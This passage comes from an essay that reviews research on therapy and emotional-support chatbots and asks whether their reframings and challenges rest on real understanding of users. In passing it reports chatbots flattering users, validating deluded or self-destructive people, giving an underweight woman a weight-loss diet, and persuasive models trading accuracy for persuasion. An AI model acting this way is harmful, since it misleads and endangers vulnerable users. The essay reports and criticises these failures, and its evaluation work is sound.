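Of the 254 participants, 121 were in the chatbot group and the rest only answered surveys. Among those who completed the follow-up a week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the other. After about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3, so the chatbot may mainly have sped up a recovery that was happening anyway. A third had dropped out by the first follow-up. More importantly, nobody in the trial talked to a chatbot that was merely supportive. Users might have improved as much by telling their story to a chatbot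 that agreed with them, and Menzel and colleagues say the next step is to compare the two kinds.

The participants' accounts are more suggestive. One wrote that the chatbot "related the loneliness to the wall that I had put up." This sounds like a reframing that used something particular about the person and surprised them. But the chatbot's instructions were that it "MUST identify at least one core limiting belief," so it would have looked for one in everybody, including people who had judged their breakup correctly.

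Another participant had come to see that they had done their best and had been "failed by someone I trusted." That may be true, but it is also a very comfortable explanation of a breakup, and the chatbot never heard from the other person. Although the chatbot disagreed with the user's self-blame, it could still have been flattering them, as the companion did when it praised the woman who gave up easily.

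### Therapy over twelve weeks

Therapy chatbots have more time to misunderstand someone and recover. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that, after 12 weeks, psychologically distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety than those in face-to-face group therapy. Students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI tended to use it more, and this sense of alliance was indirectly associated with improvement.

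This is an impressive result for a treatment, but anxiety scores and alliance ratings can't show whether the program ever told a student something unwelcome, or what happened when it misread one. Researchers could search the transcripts for places where a student says something like "No, that's not it," and check whether the next reply offers a different interpretation or only an apology. They could also check whether the mistaken interpretation comes back a week later. If it does, even a graceful apology didn't correct the program's understanding of the student.

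### Why changing a mind is not understanding it

The best-known demonstration that a chatbot can change people's minds is *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with each person over three rounds, responding to their evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

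The replies addressed each person's own reasons, so they seem to meet one of the conditions on a good reframing. But those reasons were claims about the world. To answer someone who thinks burning jet fuel couldn't have brought down a skyscraper, a model needs to know about steel, but not that he stopped believing the government when his brother came home from a war.

Later work suggests that chatbots persuade people mainly through knowledge of the subject. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the effect depended on the chatbot's use of facts and evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested political persuasion on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference compared with training or instructing models to be persuasive.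 Models persuaded people largely by filling their replies with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

A chatbot can therefore change someone's mind while knowing very little about them. Understanding someone is also not always enough to persuade them, as many people with a relative who believes a conspiracy theory have found.

### Saying no, and getting it wrong

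In *Human Kindness Is a Key Advantage in Our Competition With Chatbot Therapists* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the clinicians Frances and Ruffalo argue that a kind therapist sometimes has to say no, set limits, or confront a patient with a painful truth. They complain that chatbots validate even people who are deluded or destroying themselves. In one of their examples, a chatbot gives a 90-pound woman a "healthy" diet for reaching 80 pounds. They think therapists have the edge because therapists can tell when comfort will help and when it lets someone avoid a problem.

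Refusing the diet is obviously right, but it takes almost no understanding of the woman. A fixed rule against helping underweight people lose weight would produce the same refusal. Understanding her matters for what the chatbot says next. She may be frightened of losing control of her life, or a coach may have told her to lose weight, and the same words won't help in both cases. The breakup trial shows that developers can build a chatbot that confronts people, but not that the chatbot can tell who needs confronting, which is the ability Frances and Ruffalo care about.

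A chatbot that challenges the wrong person can also do harm. Suppose an employee is angry because a colleague has taken credit for her work all year. If a chatbot suggests that the colleague may have problems at home, she may calm down, and this would count as a success in an experiment that measured anger. But Li and Shih themselves point out that anger can motivate people to confront unfair treatment, so she might have been better off staying angry.

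Similarly, suppose the woman's sister has belittled her since childhood and her parents have always made excuses for it. If the chatbot says her sister is probably struggling, she will hear the same excuse again. She hasn't told the chatbot about her childhood, but she would still be right to feel dismissed.

People are especially likely to leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Grimm borrows the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's term "for granteds" for assumptions so familiar that people scarcely notice them. Everyone in the woman's family may know that nobody asks her sister for anything. The woman might never think to type this, though a friend who had spent one Christmas with them would have seen it. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, note that people describe their stress in varied and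 incomplete ways, and that scripted tools often can't adapt. A language model can reply fluently to an incomplete story without knowing what was left out. So it has good reason to phrase a reframing as a question, and to ask what it might be missing before it suggests that the woman is wrong.

### Whether validation has to come first

Many people would advise a friend to sympathise before disagreeing. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, empathy followed by questions weakened the gloomy belief most. It also provoked less resentment than questions alone, which people found more preachy or pressuring.

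Li and Shih also found that validation helped. In their study, 1,208 full-time workers described something at work that had made them angry and discussed it with GPT-4o for at least five rounds. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a human expert called Emily Carter. Among those who knew it was an AI, anger fell by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot only reframed the situation, and by 1.18 points when it also validated their feelings.

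Neither experiment tested whether order matters. Liu and colleagues always put empathy first when they combined it with questions, and Li and Shih told the validating chatbot to acknowledge and share the person's emotion in every reply. To test this, researchers would have to give people the same sentences in both orders.

Validation may not help at all. According to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support*, adding or removing phrases like "I totally understand why you feel sad" made no difference to how helpful people found a message. Specific suggestions they could use, including step-by-step reframing, made more difference.

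The results may differ because validation covers very different things. Li and Shih describe the psychologist Marsha Linehan's account, in which a therapist may validate someone by reflecting back what she feels, naming a feeling she has only implied, or showing how it makes sense given her history. All three take some comprehension. The instructions for GPT-4o relied more on saying that it shared the user's feeling, as in "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well." A user can't correct that, because it implies nothing about her except that she is hurt.

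Putting Linehan's kind of validation first is polite, and it also gives the woman a chance to correct the listener, as Rogers's restatements do. If she replies that she just misses her sister, the chatbot learns, before challenging her, that the question about August is irrelevant.

### How to tell what a challenge rests on

To test whether a chatbot's challenges rest on comprehension, researchers would have to let it decide when to challenge. They could prepare two versions of the woman's conversations that differ only in whether her sister offered to visit in August. A chatbot that always agrees will object to neither version, and one instructed to object will object to both. If a chatbot questions her complaint about effort only when her sister had offered to visit, its challenge depends on the facts of her life.

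The researchers could then vary her answer to the challenge:

| Her answer | A chatbot that gives way | A chatbot that insists | A chatbot that follows her reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's ridiculous." | Drops the point | Keeps it | Keeps it open |
| "She offered, but she'd cancelled on me twice before." | Drops the point | Keeps it | Revises it |
| "She offered, but she'd have come by train." | Drops the point | Keeps it | Keeps it open |

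The last answer shows whether the chatbot treats every new detail as a good objection. The test would need many people with different quarrels, each of whom had privately written down beforehand which facts would undermine the challenge and which wouldn't.

Suppose the chatbot revised its view after 85% of the relevant answers, but after only 20% of the protests and 25% of the irrelevant details. That would be strong evidence that its challenges were based on a grasp of people's reasons. If the figures were 85%, 80% and 80%, it would mostly be giving way to whatever people said. The chatbot could pass this test without the woman changing her mind about her sister, and she might still say that it didn't understand her.
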